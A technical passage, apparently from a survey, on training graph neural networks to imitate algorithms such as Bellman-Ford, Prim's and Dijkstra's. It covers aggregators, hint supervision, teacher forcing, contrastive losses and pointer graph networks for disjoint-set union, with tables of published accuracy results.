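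| Network | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes | Distance error at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing, maximum | 96.84% | 93.88% | 88.79% | 0.238 |
| Message passing, mean | 93.20% | 58.02% | 43.93% | 91.58 |
| Message passing, sum | 80.49% | 52.06% | 37.32% | infinite |
| Attention over neighbours | 60.37% | 49.71% | 44.90% | 183.6 |
| Attention over all nodes | 63.99% | 48.51% | 41.80% | 58.08 |
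| LSTM | 47.04% | 35.24% | 27.31% | 74.36 |

The mean is less than four points behind the maximum at the training size of 20 nodes but 45 points behind at 100 nodes, so testing only at the training size would have missed most of the difference. The sum's error is infinite because the growth shown in the previous table repeats at every step until the numbers overflow.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sum and the mean, because the message and update functions in these networks were linear projections, and a sum or a mean needs a more flexible message function to imitate a minimum. Such a function might have narrowed the gap at 20 nodes, but if the argument about extrapolation is right, the gap would probably have widened again on larger graphs. *Pointer Graph Networks* (2020) reports that the maximum again worked best in a later executor.

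An attention network of this kind has no direct way to add an edge weight to a neighbour's distance, because the weight influences only how much attention the neighbour gets and is never part of the message. The network can still select the best neighbour, as a maximum does, if all the attention goes to that neighbour, and Veličković and colleagues tried two methods of sharpening the attention in this way. Even at 20 nodes, the network that attended over neighbours had a distance error of 43.49, compared with 0.005 for the network that used a maximum.

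Reachability was easier. Final accuracy at 100 nodes was 99.80% with the maximum and 98.63% with the sum, since a sum of bits is at least 1 if any neighbour has been reached. Accuracy fell to 21.40% with the mean, which is only 0.06 when one of 17 neighbours has been reached. Veličković and colleagues add that every graph network could learn breadth-first search when trained on it alone, and that the mean network spent most of its capacity on shortest paths.

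They then ran the network with the maximum aggregator on graphs up to 75 times larger than those in training.

| Nodes in test graphs | 20 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predecessors, all steps | 97.13% | 90.91% | 83.08% | 77.53% | 74.90% |
| Correct predecessors, last step | 96.84% | 88.79% | 76.46% | 72.74% | 67.66% |

Veličković and colleagues call this favourable generalisation, which it is compared with the other networks. But the executor is a poor shortest-path solver on graphs of 1,500 nodes. At 67.66% accuracy, about 485 pointers in each graph are wrong, and a path is correct only if every pointer along it is correct. Even at 100 nodes, a path of five hops would be right only 55% of the time if errors were independent.

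Training on larger graphs helped a great deal. On 1,000-node graphs, a network trained on 100-node graphs got 96.25% of the final predecessors right, compared with 72.74% for one trained on 20-node graphs. The ratio of test size to training size doesn't fully explain this difference. The network trained on 20-node graphs had dropped below 89% at 100 nodes, five times its training size, while the one trained on 100-node graphs was still above 96% at ten times its training size. 100-node graphs tend to have longer paths, larger distances and nodes with more neighbours than 20-node graphs, so the network trained on them had less to extrapolate.

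### What the intermediate steps contributed

Veličković and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time to find out which parts mattered. The results are again final predecessor accuracies, all with the maximum aggregator.

| Training | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both algorithms together, with all steps | 96.84% | 93.88% | 88.79% |
| Breadth-first search first, then Bellman-Ford | 95.54% | 88.74% | 83.16% |
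| Bellman-Ford only, with all steps | 78.29% | 77.53% | 81.06% |
| Final predecessors only | 95.56% | 85.87% | 78.84% |

A network trained only on the final predecessors was almost as good as the full version at 20 nodes and ten points worse at 100. This fits the idea that a network trained only on answers can learn a shortcut suited to the training graphs. Xhonneux and colleagues saw a more extreme case with Dijkstra's algorithm. Their network, trained without intermediate steps, still got 81% of the predecessors right at 100 nodes. But it wasn't adding up edge weights, because its distances were off by roughly a hundred million on graphs where no distance could exceed 51.

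Veličković and colleagues concluded that supervising the distances is clearly beneficial. Their results support this only when the reachability task is included. Without that task, adding the distances lowered accuracy by 17 points on 20-node graphs and raised it by only two points on 100-node graphs.

They explain the value of the reachability task by the shared structure of the two algorithms, both of which pass information from neighbour to neighbour. An appendix puts this in terms of information theory. If $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ are the outputs of the two algorithms on an input $X$, and if they still share information once $X$ is known, then

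$$H(Y_A \mid X) > H(Y_A \mid Y_B, X)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Seeing one output would thus make the other easier to predict. Taken literally, the argument fails, because the output of a deterministic algorithm is completely fixed by its input and has no uncertainty left to reduce. It can only be an analogy for what a half-trained network doesn't yet know.

A simpler explanation may be that, in joint training, the network also receives the reached bits as inputs at every step. These bits distinguish real distances from placeholders for infinity, which the distances alone don't make clear. Removing the reachability task removed both this input and the extra training target, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The CLRS benchmark later included such a bit in its Bellman-Ford traces.

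Learning the two algorithms one after the other worked less well than learning them together. Xhonneux and colleagues found the same when they gave the network intermediate steps for breadth-first search but only final answers for Bellman-Ford. On graphs with 100 nodes, the network got 26.1% of predecessors wrong without breadth-first search, 24.2% when it learned breadth-first search first, and 9.6% when it learned both at once. They suspect that good parameters for one algorithm are not close to good parameters for another, so the parameters learned for the first make a poor starting point for the second. Joint training forces the processor to find parameters that serve both.

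### Differences between graph families

Bellman-Ford works equally well on every kind of graph, but the executor's accuracy varied with the kind of graph it was run on and the graphs it had trained on. The table shows its final predecessor accuracy on 100-node graphs after training on 20-node graphs.

| Test family | Trained on all seven | Trained on Erdős–Rényi only | Trained on trees only |
|---|---|---|---|
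| Ladder | 91.47% | 65.94% | 92.55% |
| Grid | 83.77% | 70.75% | 91.39% |
| Tree | 97.83% | 63.26% | 97.33% |
| Erdős–Rényi | 89.65% | 93.94% | 85.94% |
| Barabási–Albert | 88.60% | 92.90% | 75.79% |
| 4-Community | 79.65% | 86.38% | 64.04% |
| 4-Caveman | 86.96% | 90.04% | 72.06% |

Trees are the easiest family because there is only one path from the source to each node, so the network only has to work out which neighbour leads back to the source. On grids, information has to travel a long way, and an early mistake can spoil many later choices. Veličković and colleagues attribute the low score on 4-Community graphs to the rise in node degrees, which makes the network combine far more messages than it did in training.

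Ladders, grids and trees have a regular local structure, and the other four families don't. Training on one group transfers better within that group. A network trained only on trees scored higher on grids than the network trained on everything, even though a tree has only one route between any two nodes. Training on Erdős–Rényi graphs alone gave better results on all four irregular families than training on the full mixture. If each network had learned Bellman-Ford's update rule exactly, the three columns would be the same.

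### Problems with the measurements

Veličković and colleagues warn that neither of their two accuracy measures is ideal. Accuracy at the last step does not show whether the network followed the algorithm at the earlier steps. Accuracy averaged over all steps does, but a network can raise it by stopping late, because the extra steps repeat a state that is already correct.

In breadth-first search, accuracy at the last step can be misleading. On the five-node graph, a network that marks every node as reached from the start is right about three nodes after round one, four after round two and all five after round three. Its final score is 100% and its average is 80%, even though it hasn't done any searching. Veličković and colleagues plotted the accuracy at each step to detect this behaviour, which appears as a curve that starts low and rises steadily. At 100 nodes, the network with attention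 over neighbours had a final reachability score of 99.97% but an average of 92.34%, so it was making mistakes at earlier steps. The network with the maximum aggregator had a final score of 99.80% and an average of 99.92%.

They also examined which edges the trained network relied on. For a given node, they searched for the smallest set of incoming edges that preserved the network's reachability prediction, followed the most important edge in that set to the previous node, and repeated the search there, working back towards the source. The resulting path had no errors in 82.16% of cases, and 93.85% of the individual edges matched the algorithm's. However, the test used the training dataset, so it doesn't show whether these results hold on larger graphs. An error could also come from the search for important edges rather than the executor.

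### Prim's algorithm

In the executor's version of Prim's algorithm, each node has a bit that records whether it is in the tree. At every step, each node outside the tree needs one round of messages to find its lightest edge into the tree. The network then gives each outside node a score and applies a softmax over the scores, which compares nodes across the whole graph, even those without a common edge.

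| Aggregator | Next node, 20 nodes | Next node, 100 nodes | Predecessor, 20 nodes | Predecessor, 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 87.85% | 41.37% | 93.23% | 90.02% |
| Mean | 90.56% | 20.63% | 93.63% | 80.50% |
| Sum | 48.05% | 31.60% | 77.41% | 43.98% |

With the maximum aggregator, the network predicted the right next node less than half the time at 100 nodes, but nine out of ten predecessors were correct. The two scores can differ because the minimum spanning tree doesn't depend on the order in which its edges are found. Suppose the five-node graph had a sixth node, E, attached only to S by an edge of weight 1.5. Starting from S, Prim's algorithm would add B, E, A, C and D. A network that left E until last would add B, A, C, D and E. Four of its five choices would be in the wrong position, but the tree would be the same and every predecessor would be correct.

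Next-node accuracy thus measures how closely the network follows Prim's order, and predecessor accuracy measures how much of the tree is correct. At 100 nodes, the executor mostly failed to follow that order but still attached most nodes by the right edge. However, 90% predecessor accuracy means about ten wrong pointers in an average 100-node graph, and with even one wrong pointer, the result is not a minimum spanning tree.

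The intermediate steps mattered much more here than for Bellman-Ford. A network that predicted all the predecessors directly, without adding nodes one by one, got 71.02% of them right at 20 nodes and 23.61% at 100. At 100 nodes it did worse than the LSTM, which used the steps and got 40.89%.

Xhonneux and colleagues later found the same split with Dijkstra's algorithm. They trained a network on 15,000 graphs of 20 nodes. It chose the wrong next node 1.8% of the time on graphs of 20 nodes and 34.1% of the time on graphs of 100, while its error rate for predecessors rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. In a larger graph, more nodes wait in the queue at once, so the network has more chances to pick one too early. This does no harm if the node's distance is already final. Otherwise, the network settles the node at a distance that is too long, and every path through that node includes the error.

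## Choosing how much of each step to supervise

A trace contains every intermediate state of an algorithm, but training doesn't have to use all of them. At one extreme, a network gets only the correct final answers, while at the other, a programmer splits the algorithm into small operations and trains a separate network for each. Hints, which lie between these extremes, can serve only as targets, so the network has to predict every intermediate state, or also as inputs, so each step starts from an explicit copy of the previous state.

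| Supervision | What the network gets in training | What it gets in use |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | The graph, and a loss on the final output | The graph |
| Hints as targets | The same, plus a loss on every hint | The graph |
| Hints as targets and inputs | The same, plus a hint as input at every step | The graph and its own predicted hints |
| Separate subroutines | Correct inputs and outputs of one small operation | Results of earlier operations, passed on by a hand-written program |

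In the first three rows, the processor also carries its hidden state from step to step.

In the CLRS paper, Veličković and colleagues defend hints as a middle course between supervising only final answers and teaching subroutines separately. Final answers may not be enough to identify an algorithm, since some algorithms, such as Dijkstra's and Bellman-Ford, return the same pointers. Teaching subroutines separately makes the algorithm clear, but the subroutines are hard to reuse on a new task that nobody knows how to split into parts. A network trained with hints on one task can be transferred to another without needing hints for the new task.

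### Teacher forcing

When hints are inputs, the designer has to decide which hints the network receives in training. Under teacher forcing, each step starts from the correct state in the trace, regardless of the network's previous prediction. In use there is no trace, so the network has to work from its own predictions, including wrong ones. Teacher forcing makes training stable and lets all the steps run in parallel, but it doesn't train the network to handle its own errors, a weakness known as exposure bias. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off for generative models. An executor with a hidden state gains less from the parallelism, because each step still needs the hidden state from the previous one.

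Suppose a network imitates Bellman-Ford correctly on the five-node graph, except that in round two it returns 2 instead of 3 for A's distance.

| After round | Correct distances of A, C, D | Distances after the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 5, ∞ | 2, 5, ∞ |
| 3 | 3, 4, 8 | 2, 3, 8 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 7 | 2, 3, 6 |

Under teacher forcing, round three would start from the correct value of 3, and the loss would include only one small error. In use, the error spreads to C in round three and D in round four, even though the network applies the rule perfectly in both rounds. The pointers all stay correct in this example, but if the graph also had an edge S–D of weight 6.5, D should point to S but would point to C because of the false distance of 6.

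Bellman-Ford can't recover from this mistake because it always keeps the smaller value. If the network had returned 3.5 instead, the next round would have found the path through B again and corrected the distance to 3. In Dijkstra's algorithm, a distance that is too high can also persist, because the algorithm never returns to a settled node.

One way to measure the damage is to test the same model on correct states and on states produced by its own earlier choices. *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (2026) sets up this comparison for language models that choose one action at a time while an ordinary program updates the state.

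As a compromise, the original CLRS networks received the correct hints with probability 0.5 at each training step and their own predictions otherwise. A network trained this way encounters its own errors, but rarely many in a row. The chance of ten consecutive steps without a correct hint is about 0.1%, while a test run of Dijkstra's algorithm on 64 nodes provides no correct hints at any step. Scheduled sampling, which *Controllable AI* also describes, starts with correct states and gradually replaces them with the model's own output.

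Ibarz and colleagues explain that the compromise was meant to keep training numerically stable. When the hints include distances, an error in one prediction feeds into the next step and can grow until the loss is so large that training breaks down. They reduced this risk by starting with smaller weights in the encoders for numerical hints and limiting the size of each gradient, and then removed teacher forcing altogether. They also fed back probabilities instead of hard choices. If the network gives B a probability of 0.7 as A's predecessor and S 0.3, the next step receives both numbers. Training can then use the loss at a later step to adjust the earlier prediction, which is impossible if the network passes on only its top choice.

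In an experiment that undid the improvements to the 30-algorithm network one after another, restoring teacher forcing lowered performance the most. In networks trained on a single algorithm, teacher forcing clearly hurt sorting and Kruskal's algorithm for minimum spanning trees, but it helped with a simple form of string matching. On graphs of 64 nodes, the full set of changes raised the score to 96.05% for Dijkstra's algorithm and 97.39% for Bellman-Ford, each about five points above the original message-passing network. Those gains also reflect new training data and a new processor, so they don't isolate the effect of removing teacher forcing.

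The balance between hints and answers may matter too. Ibarz and colleagues cut traces into segments of 16 steps to save memory. Only a segment that contains the end of a trace has an output loss, so the hints in long traces count for more relative to the answer. Performance improved significantly on average and fell only on Bellman-Ford. They attribute the improvement to the change in weighting, but cutting the traces also stopped gradients from flowing between segments, which may have contributed.

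### Separately trained subroutines

Exposure bias would be harmless if every step were exact, because the network's own state would then always equal the correct one. *Neural Execution Engines* (Yan, Swersky and colleagues, 2020) came close to this by giving each network a very small task, such as finding the smallest number in a list or adding two numbers. Numbers enter and leave each network as strings of eight bits, so a slight inaccuracy inside the network disappears as long as every output bit rounds to the correct value.

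A hand-written program combines these networks into Dijkstra's algorithm. After it settles B in the five-node graph, the addition network computes 1 + 2 = 3 for the path to A. The minimum network then compares 3 with A's old distance of 4 and keeps 3. The same network also picks the next node to settle from all the unsettled nodes. A mask hides the settled nodes, and the network's choice updates the mask for the next call. Yan and colleagues had trained the minimum network for sorting and reused it here without retraining.

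The mask was meant to fix a failure observed in sorting. An ordinary transformer, trained on lists of up to eight numbers, got less than 10% of the output right on lists of 100, because its attention spread over more numbers as the lists grew. With the mask, the minimum network had to process only the numbers not yet sorted, and the system sorted lists of 100 without error.

Yan and colleagues trained on graphs of up to 8 nodes and tested on 100 random graphs at each size up to 100 nodes. Shortest-path accuracy was 100% at every size except 92 and 97 nodes, where it was 99.99% and 99.98%. For Prim's algorithm, they counted a result as correct only if the whole set of edges was a minimum spanning tree, and still reached 100%.

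These scores are far above those of the 2019 executor, but the networks had much less to learn. The program already contained the loop, the queue and the order of operations, which an executor has to learn from traces. Eight bits also can't represent a distance above 255, so long routes would need a network trained on larger numbers. That may be feasible, since the addition network was right 96.53% of the time even when its training data included only 64 of the 256 possible numbers. But at that error rate, a distance computed with 20 additions would be correct only about half the time.

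### The case against hints

In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) question whether executors need hints at all. Researchers have to design hints for every algorithm, and a design that suits message passing may not suit a transformer. Hints also tie the network to the algorithm's order of steps, even if the network could do the work in parallel.

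They demonstrated this with insertion sort on lists of 64 items, comparing each network's intermediate predictions with its final answer. When trained without hints, the network set almost all its pointers to their final values within the first few steps, so it was sorting largely in parallel. The network trained with hints kept some of the algorithm's sequential order, but its intermediate pointers were largely unrelated to its final output. It may have learned the trace and the answer as two separate tasks.

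*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) provides similar evidence. As summarized in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026), it found that the standard CLRS network for insertion sort learns its hints only weakly, and that the network's hidden states often contain the sorted list before the algorithm would have finished. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also found that some networks trained on breadth-first search reproduced every hint on 6,000 training graphs but still failed on graphs that were both deep and dense.

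Removing hints from a CLRS network normally also removes part of its computation. With hints, the network decodes its hidden state into a prediction and encodes that prediction again for the next step, which works like an extra round of message passing. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova kept this loop but applied no loss to its contents. The network produces a value for every pair of nodes that it takes as input at the next step, and training can give these values any meaning. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also left out the position feature wherever the answer didn't depend on it, and ran the network for five steps per node on graph problems, or 320 steps at 64 nodes.

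The table compares four versions of the same network on inputs of 64 items. Bevilacqua and colleagues developed Hint-ReLIC, a different way of using hints.

| Algorithm | No hints | Ordinary hints | Hint-ReLIC | No hints, with feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | 95.01% | 93.41% | 97.74% | 96.97% |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.26% | 96.67% | 95.54% | 95.25% |
| Breadth-first search | 99.89% | 99.64% | 99.00% | 99.95% |
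| Prim | 85.33% | 87.64% | 87.97% | 85.70% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 40.80% | 46.51% | 72.23% | 42.16% |
| Insertion sort | 77.29% | 75.28% | 92.70% | 90.67% |

The version with the feedback loop beat ordinary hints on 14 of 18 algorithms. The four exceptions were all graph algorithms: Bellman-Ford, Prim, depth-first search and Floyd-Warshall, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes. For Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford, the differences are too small to show which method is better. Ibarz and colleagues had reported 96.05% for Dijkstra's algorithm with ordinary hints, but Bevilacqua and colleagues got 93.41% when they retrained the same design. That gap of 2.64 points is larger than the gaps between some of the methods in the table.

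### Comparing inputs with the same trace

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also found a way to guide the intermediate steps without recording them. Any sorting algorithm that works by comparisons does the same thing on the lists 5, 2, 9 and 50, 20, 90, because the numbers are in the same relative order. The network should therefore treat the two lists alike at every step. For an input $X$ and a second input $X'$ with the same trace, they add the loss

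$$L_t = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp \phi\big(f_t(X,i),\, f_t(X',i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp \phi\big(f_t(X,i),\, f_t(X',j)\big)}$$

where $f_t(X,i)$ is the vector of node $i$ after step $t$, and $\phi$ is a learned measure of similarity. The loss is low if each node's vector resembles that of the same node in the other input more than it resembles the vectors of other nodes. This is called a contrastive loss. It raised the sorting score from 90.67% to 98.74%.

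The same idea applies in principle to minimum spanning trees, which depend only on the order of the edge weights, but it made almost no difference there. Results went from 92.89% to 93.15% for Kruskal's algorithm and from 85.70% to 85.20% for Prim's.

Shortest paths depend on sums of weights, so keeping the weights in the same order isn't enough to preserve them. In the five-node graph, suppose the weight of B–A rises from 2 to 2.9 and the weight of S–A falls from 4 to 3.5. The order of the weights and the minimum spanning tree stay the same, but the path S–B–A now has length 3.9, so the shortest path from S to A is the direct edge. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number would preserve every shortest path, but Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found such examples uninformative because the network's layer normalisation, which rescales its vectors, already removes most of the difference.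 Their objective therefore doesn't help with Dijkstra or Bellman-Ford.

### Comparing inputs with the same next step

Bevilacqua and colleagues had published Hint-ReLIC a few months earlier. They agreed that ordinary hints help a network follow the trace more than they improve its final answer, but they thought that training was using the hints badly. A single step of an algorithm usually depends on only a small part of the current state. They call this part $X_t^s$ and the rest $X_t^c$. If $Y_{t+1}$ is the next value of a hint, then

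$$p^{\mathrm{do}(X_t^c = x)}(Y_{t+1} \mid X_t^s) = p^{\mathrm{do}(X_t^c = x')}(Y_{t+1} \mid X_t^s)$$

for any two values $x$ and $x'$. The "do" means that someone sets the irrelevant part to that value. In words, changing the irrelevant part never changes the next step.

The method turns this into training examples by enlarging a graph in ways that leave the next step unchanged. For Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford, it adds a group of nodes with no connection to the original graph. If the five-node graph gains two nodes E and F, linked only to each other, A's predecessor is still S after round one and B after round two. A contrastive loss, nearly the same as the one above, replaces the usual loss on the hints. It pushes the network to represent "A points to B" the same way in both graphs, and differently from "A points to S" or "A points to E". A second term penalises any remaining difference between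 the predicted probabilities in the two graphs.

Bevilacqua and colleagues proved that if such changes don't affect a network's representations, they don't affect its next-step prediction either. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a network, and it covers only the kinds of change used in training. Adding a separate group of nodes trains the network to ignore irrelevant nodes, which is useful because a CLRS processor sends messages between every pair of nodes. But the added nodes don't give the original nodes more neighbours or lengthen any shortest path, so they don't prepare the network for those features of larger graphs.

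The gains were correspondingly uneven. Hint-ReLIC raised the score for Dijkstra's algorithm by about four points but lowered the score for Bellman-Ford by one, which is within the variation between runs. Its largest gains on graphs were for Floyd-Warshall and strongly connected components, with the score for the latter rising from 38.53% to 76.79%. Part of the improvement could have come from another change, an extra hint that marks which nodes point to each node. But on its own this hint lowered the Dijkstra score to 91.50%, so the gain there must have come from the new loss.

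### Supervising the encoder

A loss on the next hint doesn't show whether a mistake came from the processor or from an encoder that had already lost the necessary information. Huang, Peng and colleagues, in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, therefore give the encoder a task of its own. A second set of decoders has to recover the current state from the encoder's output before the processor has used it. The total loss is

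$$L = \sum_t \big(L^{(t)}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L^{(t)}_{\text{rec}}\big)$$

where the first term measures errors in the next state, the second measures errors in the recovered current state, and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

A stronger version, with $\lambda$ set to 1, hides some of the hints by setting them to zero, and the encoder has to fill them in. It can do this because the parts of a state are related. In the trace of Dijkstra's algorithm after step 2, for example, the current node is B, so B must be settled even if that bit is hidden. A's distance must be B's distance plus the weight of the edge between them, because A points to B.

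Huang and colleagues added each version to the network of Ibarz and colleagues. The network's average score over all 30 algorithms rose from 83.63% to 87.11% with plain reconstruction and to 88.41% with hidden hints. Its average on the graph algorithms rose from 86.68% to 93.75% and 94.74%, respectively, and its score on depth-first search rose from about 60% to nearly 100%. The figures for hidden hints are somewhat inflated because they are the best results from five different shares of hidden hints. Huang and colleagues also gave the encoder a message-passing layer, which adds an exchange between neighbours to each step and may explain part of the gain. Training took 0.79 GPU hours with plain reconstruction and 1.30 with hidden hints, compared with 0.52 for the original network.

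### Training without hints in 2026

The highest CLRS averages now come from networks that use few hints or none. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) describes a network that keeps a vector for every pair of nodes instead of one for every node. Training it without hints rather than with them improved the results on most algorithms and on inputs of up to 256 items. The score on Floyd-Warshall rose from 64.20% to 96.20%, but the score on depth-first search fell from 100% to 75.10%.

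Depth-first search was thus the clearest remaining example of an algorithm that needed hints. Then Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained a network on answers alone, and it got depth-first search right on every test graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes. This network also keeps a vector for every pair of nodes, but it passes on only the results of exact comparisons. A more general version averaged 97.04% over the 30 algorithms, also without hints. FloydNet's best average is 96.64%, and Mohsenvand notes that 10 of the 30 scores in that average come from training with hints.

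Better examples can partly replace hints. On strongly connected components, Mohsenvand's network made mistakes on cases that small random graphs seldom contain. Mohsenvand ran several saved versions of the network on small graphs, changing one edge at a time, and added the graphs on which the versions gave different answers to the training set. The score rose from 90.0% to 97.1%. Final answers had left room for wrong solutions partly because the training graphs didn't include the cases that would have ruled them out.

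These results don't show that an ordinary message-passing network can do without hints. A network that stores a vector for every pair of nodes has room for intermediate results that a node-based network must fit into far fewer vectors. But its computation per step grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so a graph with ten times as many nodes takes a thousand times as much computation per step.

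### What speaks for each option

Training on final answers alone is the best starting point when the network is large enough to learn its own method and nobody needs to follow its steps. It is also the only option when no trace of the algorithm's steps is available. The choice is less clear for a small message-passing network, because the 2019 executor scored ten points lower on 100-node graphs when it was trained only on final pointers.

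Using hints only as targets gives the network more guidance without exposing it to a mismatch between correct and predicted inputs. But the network must then keep the algorithm's whole state in its hidden state, where errors are hard to see.

Feeding the hints back makes the state explicit, so a user can find the first step that went wrong. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) points out that hints must contain enough information to guide the network without making the task needlessly complex. The evidence favours training on the network's own predictions once training is stable enough. Ordinary hints remain competitive for Bellman-Ford, while for Dijkstra's algorithm Hint-ReLIC has the best score among the methods compared here.

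Separate subroutines are the most accurate choice for someone who knows the algorithm and can write the program that connects them, but that person could usually write the addition and comparison subroutines too.

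## Predicting pointers and learning data structures

The executors described so far send messages along the edges of the input graph or between all pairs of nodes. Many algorithms also rely on links that they create and change as they run. These links form a data structure, and an executor can learn to predict them.

Kruskal's algorithm finds a minimum spanning tree by going through the edges from lightest to heaviest and adding each one unless it would close a cycle. An edge closes a cycle if the edges already chosen connect its two ends. In the five-node graph, the algorithm adds S–B, A–C, B–A and C–D, then rejects S–A and B–C. A few rounds of messages along the chosen edges would show that S and A are connected. In a chain of 1,000 nodes, the same check on the two end nodes would take hundreds of rounds. The survey *Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks* (2021)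 uses such a chain to show that the number of rounds can grow in proportion to the number of nodes.

Dijkstra's algorithm has to find the closest node in its queue at every step, and the nodes in the queue may be far apart in the graph. Programs often store the queue as a heap, a tree in which no node has a smaller distance than its parent. The closest node is always at the top, and removing it changes only about as many links as the logarithm of the queue's length. An executor doesn't need a heap if all pairs of nodes exchange messages, but each node then has to pick out the few relevant messages from a set that grows with the graph.

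### A disjoint-set union by hand

For Kruskal's cycle check, programs use a data structure called a disjoint-set union, in which every node has one pointer. Following the pointers from any node leads to a root, which points to itself, and two nodes are connected if they lead to the same root. To merge two sets, the program makes one root point to the other. In the version used here, each node has a random priority, and the root with the higher priority remains a root. Every search also redirects the nodes it passes through to point straight to the root. This path compression shortens later searches.

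Suppose the priorities are 0.3 for S, 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.9 for D. The table shows where each node points after Kruskal's algorithm checks each edge.

| Edge checked | S | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | S | A | B | C | D | |
| S–B | B | A | B | C | D | merged |
| A–C | B | A | B | A | D | merged |
| B–A | B | A | A | A | D | merged |
| C–D | B | D | A | A | D | merged |
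| S–A | D | D | D | A | D | already connected |
| B–C | D | D | D | D | D | already connected |

Before the check of S–A, the path from S to its root has three links, S to B to A to D. The check shortens it to one link, a pointer from S directly to D. The input graph has no edge between S and D, so ordinary message passing could not use this shortcut.

### One step of a pointer graph network

In *Pointer Graph Networks*, Veličković, Buesing and colleagues trained a network to maintain such pointers. Each check-and-merge operation is one step. Each node's input is its priority and a bit that marks whether it is one of the two nodes being checked. As in the 2019 executor, each step runs one round of message passing with a maximum aggregator, but the messages travel along the current pointers. To answer whether the two nodes were connected, a decoder takes the maximum of each vector component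 over all nodes.

The network then updates the pointers. It computes two vectors from each node's new hidden state $h_i$, a query $q_i = W_q h_i$ and a key $k_i = W_k h_i$, where $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices. The dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ is the score for a pointer from node $i$ to node $j$, and a softmax turns these scores into pointer probabilities $\alpha_{ij}$.

Each node's candidate target is the node with the highest probability. But most operations change only a few pointers, so a separate small network predicts a mask $\mu_i$ for each node. If $\mu_i = 1$, the node keeps its old pointer, and if $\mu_i = 0$, it takes the new target:

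$$\tilde\Pi_{ij}^{(t)} = \mu_i\, \tilde\Pi_{ij}^{(t-1)} + (1-\mu_i)\,\mathbb{1}\big[\,j = \arg\max_m \alpha_{im}\big]$$

Here $\tilde\Pi_{ij}$ is 1 if node $i$ points to node $j$ and 0 otherwise. In the check of S–A, the search passes through S, B, A and D, so the correct mask is 0 for these four nodes and 1 for C. Finally, the network makes every link two-way for use in the next step, so if S points to D, messages can travel in both directions between them.

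Training minimizes the sum of three losses: one for errors in the yes-or-no answers, the cross-entropy between the probabilities $\alpha_{ij}$ and the true pointers, and the binary cross-entropy for the masks. The true pointers and masks come from running the real data structure, and training uses teacher forcing for both. The losses apply directly to the probabilities behind the hard choices of target and mask, so these choices don't block the gradients as they normally would.

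Veličković, Buesing and colleagues found no significant improvement from using more than one round of messages per operation, though they expect harder tasks to need a number of rounds that depends on the size of the input. Before the check of S–A, S is three links away from its root, D, so one round cannot carry the root's identity to S. The hidden states may already contain part of this information from earlier operations.

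### Results on two data structures

The training set had 70 sequences of 30 random operations on 20 entities, the paper's term for nodes. The test sets had 35 sequences each, with up to 150 operations on 100 entities. Besides disjoint sets, Veličković, Buesing and colleagues used link/cut trees, which track connections in a graph without cycles when edges can be removed as well as added. Link/cut trees are much harder to imitate. They divide each tree of the graph into paths and store every path as a separate search tree, which is rearranged at each access. Their pointers can therefore differ greatly from the edges of the graph.

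The table shows F1 scores averaged over five training runs. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the network finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Network | Disjoint sets, 20 | Disjoint sets, 100 | Link/cut trees, 20 | Link/cut trees, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each node processed separately | 0.870 | 0.547 | 0.515 | 0.441 |
| Messages between all pairs | 0.892 | 0.733 | 0.558 | 0.401 |
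| Pointers without masks | 0.910 | 0.499 | 0.524 | 0.353 |
| Pointers with masks | 0.895 | 0.866 | 0.651 | 0.616 |
| True pointers supplied | 0.944 | 0.968 | 0.776 | 0.636 |

On disjoint sets, the network without masks was the best of the learned versions at the training size and the worst at 100 entities. It has to predict every pointer again after every operation, so it has 150 chances to get each pointer wrong. Masks allow a network to keep a correct pointer unchanged for many steps.

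A network that has learned very little can still get a high F1 score. In the paper's pseudocode, the answer is positive when an operation merges two sets. About 94 of 150 random operations on 100 entities do this, so a program that always gave the positive answer would score about 0.77. The pointer graph network is clearly better than that, but the network that sends messages between all pairs is not.

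The advantage also doesn't hold on every task. In the CLRS benchmark, a baseline pointer graph network averaged 52.31% over the 30 algorithms, about one point more than ordinary message passing.

### Wrong pointers, right answers

For disjoint sets, the share of pointers that the network with masks predicted correctly fell from 76.9% at 20 entities to 55.0% at 100. Without masks, it fell from 80.3% to 20.3%. For link/cut trees, the network with masks predicted 53.2% of the pointers correctly at 100 entities.

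Mismatched pointers can still represent the right sets. After the fourth merge in the worked example, the true pointers of S, A, B, C and D are B, D, A, A and D. If all five nodes pointed to D instead, only the pointers of A and D would match the true ones, giving an accuracy of 40%. The set would still be the same, and every node would be at most one link from the root.

Veličković, Buesing and colleagues saw something similar in a deliberately difficult test case. They merged neighbouring nodes in order of priority, which makes the true structure a single long chain. The learned pointers represented the correct sets at every step, but their chain was only half as deep as the true one. They suggest that the loss on the answers pushed the pointers towards a shallower structure, which suits message passing because it needs fewer rounds. Parallel algorithms use a more systematic version of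 this idea, called pointer jumping. In each round, every node replaces its pointer with its parent's pointer. This halves the distance to the root, so ten rounds are enough for a chain of 1,000 nodes.

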